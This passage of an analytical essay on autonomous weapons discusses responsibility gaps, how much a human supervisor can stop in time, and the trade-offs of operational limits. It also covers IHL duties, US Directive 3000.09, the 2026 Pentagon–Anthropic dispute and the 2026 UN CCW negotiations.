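According to Hepworth and colleagues, a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to deploy these weapons. Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known argument against this in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge for this. But the programmers built a machine that makes its own choices, the officer who sent it did not choose this attack, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible.

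Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when nobody can answer for what a weapon does. Sparrow believes that someone must be able to answer for each death in a war, and that killing people without this treats them "like vermin". He concludes that using a weapon that creates such a gap is unethical.

His argument is famous, but it covers only machines that act on something like their own desires and values. He writes that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical questions. The frigate's gun belongs with those. He accepts that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the increasing pace of battle to push armed forces into dropping that requirement.

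Several philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the problem to drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to avoid a crash is still to blame for drinking before driving. By the same reasoning, a captain who switches on the gun near an airport without asking about flights is to blame, even if nobody could have stopped the shot.

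These replies work well when someone was careless, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. A general may volunteer to take the blame, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intent, and punishing the general for something nobody could have foreseen would be unfair.

A person who had little control over an automated system can also be wrongly blamed for its failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system.

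One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the instruments made it look as if there was too much water, so the operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Headlines blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident, and the designers had left out a direct indicator of the water level.

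On the frigate, blame would likely fall on the sailor at the console, who has orders to hold fire if anything looks wrong. If the gun destroyed a friendly aircraft two seconds after detecting it, an inquiry could find that the sailor was trained and present but did not press the button to stop it, although no human could have pressed it in time. A navy that adds a supervisor mainly to reassure the public may end up with someone to blame and no more control over the weapon than before.

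Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public argues only about the operator. It proposes also examining the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area. This is sensible, but Annett and Giordano warn that as more authority moves to designers and commanders, it becomes harder to attribute a particular result to any one of them. A navy could reduce this problem by recording, before the ship sails, who set each limit and what the supervisor can realistically stop.

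### What a supervisor can stop

A weapon keeps firing while its supervisor reacts:

engagements before a stop takes effect = firing rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit)

Suppose a weapon starts a new engagement every two seconds. Its supervisor needs 12 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 5 to decide to stop the weapon, and the order takes 3 seconds to reach it and take effect. The weapon starts ten engagements in those 20 seconds. The table gives averages for other cases.

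| Time between engagements | 5-second delay | 20-second delay | 60-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 seconds | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Eliminating the three-second transmission delay would prevent only one or two of the ten engagements. Noticing the problem takes the longest in this example, and it may be hard to speed up because the first sign of a problem is often a wrong engagement. A supervisor who learns of the problem that way can prevent a second wrong engagement, but not the first.

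Groups of weapons make the problem worse because their firing rates add up. If each of 100 drones attacks only once every two minutes, the group still carries out about 17 attacks in 20 seconds. If jamming blocks the order to stop, the drones stop only when they run out of targets or ammunition, or reach a limit someone set beforehand.

A commander can use the formula to set the firing rate. If the delay is 20 seconds and the commander will accept no more than one engagement in that time, the weapon has to wait 20 seconds between engagements. A drone hunting for trucks might still be useful at that pace, but a gun facing four missiles would not.

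### Limits and what they cost in combat

Limits that people set beforehand still work when a supervisor is too slow or the radio fails, but the enemy can exploit them. For instance, the captain could restrict the *type of target* by telling the gun to ignore anything slower than 150 metres per second. This would spare helicopters and most light aircraft. It would also let through a Shahed drone, which flies at about 50 metres per second, so the crew would need another way to stop slow drones.

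A smaller area contains fewer civilians, and the commander can study it more closely. But a target that drives across the boundary escapes, and an enemy who works out the boundary can stay outside it. The direction that the frigate's captain blocked to protect the helicopter is also the best direction for attacking the ship.

Limiting the *duration* makes someone reassess the situation before it has changed too much. If the gun left automatic mode every 30 minutes unless the captain renewed the order, the captain would have to reconsider the surroundings 16 times in eight hours. But a crew busy fighting a fire might miss a renewal just as a missile arrived, and an attack drone with the same limit couldn't wait for a launcher that stays hidden until evening.

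A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a slow reaction. With a cap of three, the weapon that fires every two seconds would stop after three engagements instead of ten. An enemy could use up the cap by sending three cheap decoys ahead of the real missile.

Other measures suit targets that people approve one at a time. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* compares a commander who relies on software to a conductor who still stands on the podium while others increasingly set the tempo. A minimum review time would give the officer back some control over the pace. Waiting five minutes per target would matter little against a bunker, but a mobile rocket launcher might drive off during the review. The rule should also require the officer to consult a separate source, since an officer could let the time pass without thinking about the target.

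A headquarters could also cap the number of targets that one person may approve. Thirty an hour would allow an average of two minutes each, but without a minimum review time, an officer could still rush through all 30 in the last five minutes. The extra staff would not cost much. American forces struck about 42 targets an hour on the first day of the Iran war. At a steady pace, two officers on duty could have approved them all within the cap, and four could have given each target five minutes. The greater difficulty would come in the busiest hour, when a commander wants one trusted officer to clear a backlog faster than the cap allows. If the cap counted only approvals, an officer could still reject as many doubtful targets as necessary.

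Automatic pauses would stop a weapon when something unusual happened, such as a sudden burst of engagements or a disagreement between two sensors. The Chicago exchange's five-second trading pause in 2010 worked this way. But a missile flying at 850 metres per second covers more than four kilometres in five seconds, nearly three times the effective range of the Phalanx. An enemy who learned what triggered the pause would also trigger it on purpose. A pause is usually less harmful for a drone searching for trucks, which can circle for a minute while someone checks.

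The last resort is to shut the weapon down. The sailor on the frigate can switch off the gun without a radio link, but the ship then loses its last defence against a missile. The designers of a remote weapon must decide what it does when it loses contact. If it shuts down, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it. A commander might reasonably let a drone keep hunting warships on the open sea after it loses contact, but have it crash in the nearest empty field if it is close to a town. The shutdown order also needs protection against hackers, who might otherwise use it to disable a whole fleet.

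## What the law of war, national policy and the UN talks require

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks. Several of those duties take time, but no treaty sets a minimum review time or limits how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets. Governments disagree about whether new rules should protect the time those duties take.

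### Legal duties that take time

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of these duties. The United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye never joined the treaty, but its core rules on attacks are also part of customary law, which binds every state.

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so a Patriot crew with one minute is required to do less checking than planners with two weeks. A headquarters that decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day could therefore claim that the pace left no time for further checks. That excuse is reasonable if an incoming missile set the pace, but much weaker if the attackers chose it, as the United States and Israel did when they picked the date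 of their first strikes on Iran.

Attackers must also weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage, and refrain if the harm would be excessive. Software can estimate a blast radius in a moment, but someone still has to decide how much military advantage destroying the target would bring at that time, and whether it justifies the risk to nearby civilians.

Once it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, or that striking it would do excessive harm to civilians, the attackers have to cancel the strike or put it on hold. Nobody can call back an artillery shell during its forty seconds in the air. Failing to cancel is harder to excuse when a drone searches for ten hours without a radio link, because the facts may change completely without anyone finding out. Attackers must also take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, which could mean choosing one that somebody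 can recall. This is a good reply to a commander who argues that the duty to cancel never applied because nothing became apparent.

Finally, soldiers may not attack people who are clearly surrendering or who are too badly wounded to fight. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He thinks it could be if the targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact, since nobody can surrender to a shell in flight either. The longer the weapon searches, the more chances its targets have to surrender, and the less acceptable he finds its use.

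Teaching the software to recognise a white flag would solve only part of this problem. Soldiers also surrender by dropping their rifles or walking out with their hands up, and a machine that always spared anyone under a white flag would tempt some of them to fake surrender and then attack. That is a war crime, but soldiers might feel less reluctant to deceive a machine than a person.

### Can a commander meet these duties before launch?

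In *Out of the Loop* (2013), American military law specialists Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that advance judgement can be enough. Software could estimate the likely civilian harm, while people decide beforehand how much harm each kind of target would justify. Commanders could set these thresholds cautiously and adjust them as the fighting changed.

In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), the Swiss legal scholar Marco Sassòli points out that a target's military value depends on the rest of the battle, so a machine would need constant updates about operations and plans to adjust the level of civilian risk it allows. Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon to hunt rocket launchers that are shelling a town, and accepts some risk to nearby farmers. At two o'clock the shelling stops because the two sides have agreed to a truce. A drone that had lost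 its communications link would still apply the level of risk set at noon.

Both sides accept that the law binds people, not machines. They disagree mostly about how long a person's judgement remains valid. That question matters far less for a ship's gun on the open sea than for a drone looking for soldiers in a town.

### The Pentagon's directive

No US law or policy bans autonomous weapons. The main American rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

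The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase calls for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could therefore comply without watching any particular attack. Under the directive, a weapon should still complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it should stop or request further instructions.

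Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The reviewers include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that testing has been realistic and that the design keeps the risk of unintended engagements low. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive this review, but not the separate legal review.

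Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in a similar way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

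The exemptions for defence are sensible because they cover the cases in which waiting for a person is most dangerous. The US Navy can buy a gun like the Phalanx without the extra review, but a drone that finds and attacks trucks by itself needs it. However, the directive is a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it.

A rewrite was under way in 2026. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The government had not published a new version by late September, so outsiders could not yet tell whether it would keep the phrase about human judgement.

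### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon also argued with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, about who should set the limits on how the company's AI could be used. Anthropic's language model Claude ran on the military's classified networks, under terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to drop both conditions. Hegseth's January AI strategy had told officials to write "any lawful use" into their contracts with AI companies.

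On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. the next day to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement later on the 26th. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and wrote that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. But he objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

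The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Agencies had six months to phase Claude out, which helps explain why the military was still using it when the war with Iran began a day later. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

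The public statements are well documented, but accounts of the private talks are less reliable. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked whether Claude could help if a nuclear missile were flying towards the United States, and a defence official complained that Amodei had suggested they call him. Anthropic called that account false and said it had agreed to missile defence. In any case, the hypothetical was a strange test of the dispute, because missile defence is the use of autonomy that critics object to least.

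Neither side publicly described a specific weapon that the Pentagon wanted to build with Claude. The disagreement was about authority, and the Pentagon could reasonably say that elected leaders, not a software company, should decide which lawful operations to conduct. But no law requires a person to approve each attack, so a lawful operation can include attacks that no person individually approved. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced the day after Amodei's refusal took effect, bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If a new Directive 3000.09 required less control, that restriction would weaken too.

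### The elements of 4 September

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 its members asked an expert group to formulate elements of a possible "instrument", which could be a treaty or something weaker. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had "stopped the clock" that afternoon so that delegates could keep negotiating, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

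The report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, describes the weapons by capability. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a manufacturer can't avoid the description by selling an autonomous drone as a piloted one. A drone whose operator approves every target still counts if it could attack without approval. The description determines only what the rules would cover, so meeting it doesn't make a drone illegal.

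The chair told states preparing for the November conference that the agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements also list measures for exercising that control and require that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Support for the word "meaningful" had already weakened, and the UN disarmament office, UNODA, listed a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

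States expected very different things from the same words. Türkiye put on record that "control" and "judgement" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also said that the paragraph on mission parameters allows autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Governments could accept the text whether they want an officer to examine every target or think a commander can authorise a week of attacks.

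Earlier drafts were more specific about limits on use. CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for restrictions on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also required that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. The draft set no time limit for "timely", and a weapon that takes 20 seconds to stop can carry out ten more engagements in that time. The "and/or" would also have permitted a weapon that nobody could switch off, provided that it eventually disabled itself. Negotiators were considering these provisions nine months earlier, and they are not the adopted wording.

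Several safeguards disappeared in the final days:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Required | References removed |
| Explainability and traceability | Required | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Design and development | Included | References removed |
| Applicable law | International law generally | IHL only |

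Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that the two countries made their changes on the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and 谭 writes that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Post also found that the two countries had forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

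Losing that requirement affects review time most. It would have let states argue about what counts as a review, though it would not have fixed a number of minutes. Removing predictability particularly weakens advance control, because a captain who can't predict what a gun will shoot at has little basis for setting its limits.

### What the ICRC finds missing

In August, even before these deletions, the International Committee of the Red Cross endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two further rules in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

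The first would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It adds that a force whose weapons keep killing regardless may violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

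The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian object can temporarily become a lawful target because of how soldiers use it. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying only civilians. An autonomous weapon might recognise the bus correctly but attack it after the troops have left. A tank remains a military object from one hour to the next, so a judgement made in advance about tanks stays valid for longer. The December draft included this restriction, but the July draft did not.

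These proposals would permit a gun that shoots down missiles but forbid the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. They would also ban some militarily useful weapons, such as a drone that attacks infantry despite heavy jamming. The ICRC considers the restrictions worthwhile despite this, but the United States and Russia do not.

The ICRC's proposals and the September elements do little to regulate decision-support software. With Maven, and with Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, a person approves each target, so on an ordinary reading neither system fits the description of an autonomous weapon. Only the literal reading that worried Aurel Sari at EJIL: Talk! might cover some of the software. The duties to verify and weigh still apply to attacks that use these systems, but there is no agreed rule for how an officer should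 check a machine's recommendation.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group handed its text to a conference that reviews the CCW every five years. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the convention's membership. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that a year earlier, Brazil spoke for only 42 states when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Guardian counted more than 100 states that wanted new law in some form.

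European states were split. France, Germany, Italy and Ireland belonged to a coalition of 50 that asked in October for a group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian. Britain did not sign because it wanted a new mandate that built on the September report and could win broad support. Austria joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations. It had warned in September that more discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing.

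The United States preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with IHL. The Science Diplomat reported that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. China was less definite, supporting the development of rules within the CCW and asking for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. That wording would allow it to back a treaty without pressing reluctant powers to accept one.

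CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Magnus Løvold, who followed the talks closely and writes for a newsletter from the campaign group Lex International, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text was weakened almost hour by hour. A majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

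The conference adopted that version on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with meetings due in March and August 2027. States left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### Progress or collapse

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be judged favourably or unfavourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal within the year. The Guardian reported that the treaty talks had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said that states had put off the problem for another two years.

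In their 2023 mandate, states asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In the 2026 mandate, they asked for the instrument itself and set a date for it. Russia, the United States and China have also all accepted a description of the weapons. That is real progress for talks that began in 2014. But the instrument's legal form is still undecided, and every state kept its veto. People who compared the result with the majority's proposal had good reason to call it a failure.

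A serious advantage of consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks, but its record on new rules is poor. The CCW last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty should negotiate it outside the CCW.

States that favor negotiating limits on autonomous weapons have enough votes to start talks through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution urging the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of a possible agreement with a view to future negotiations. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier but joined Russia in opposing this one. Such resolutions don't bind states, so a state may vote for one without being willing to accept limits on its own weapons.

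Campaigners point to the treaties that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, and it made the weapon disreputable even among some countries that did not join. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure if its members faced an army that had kept such weapons.
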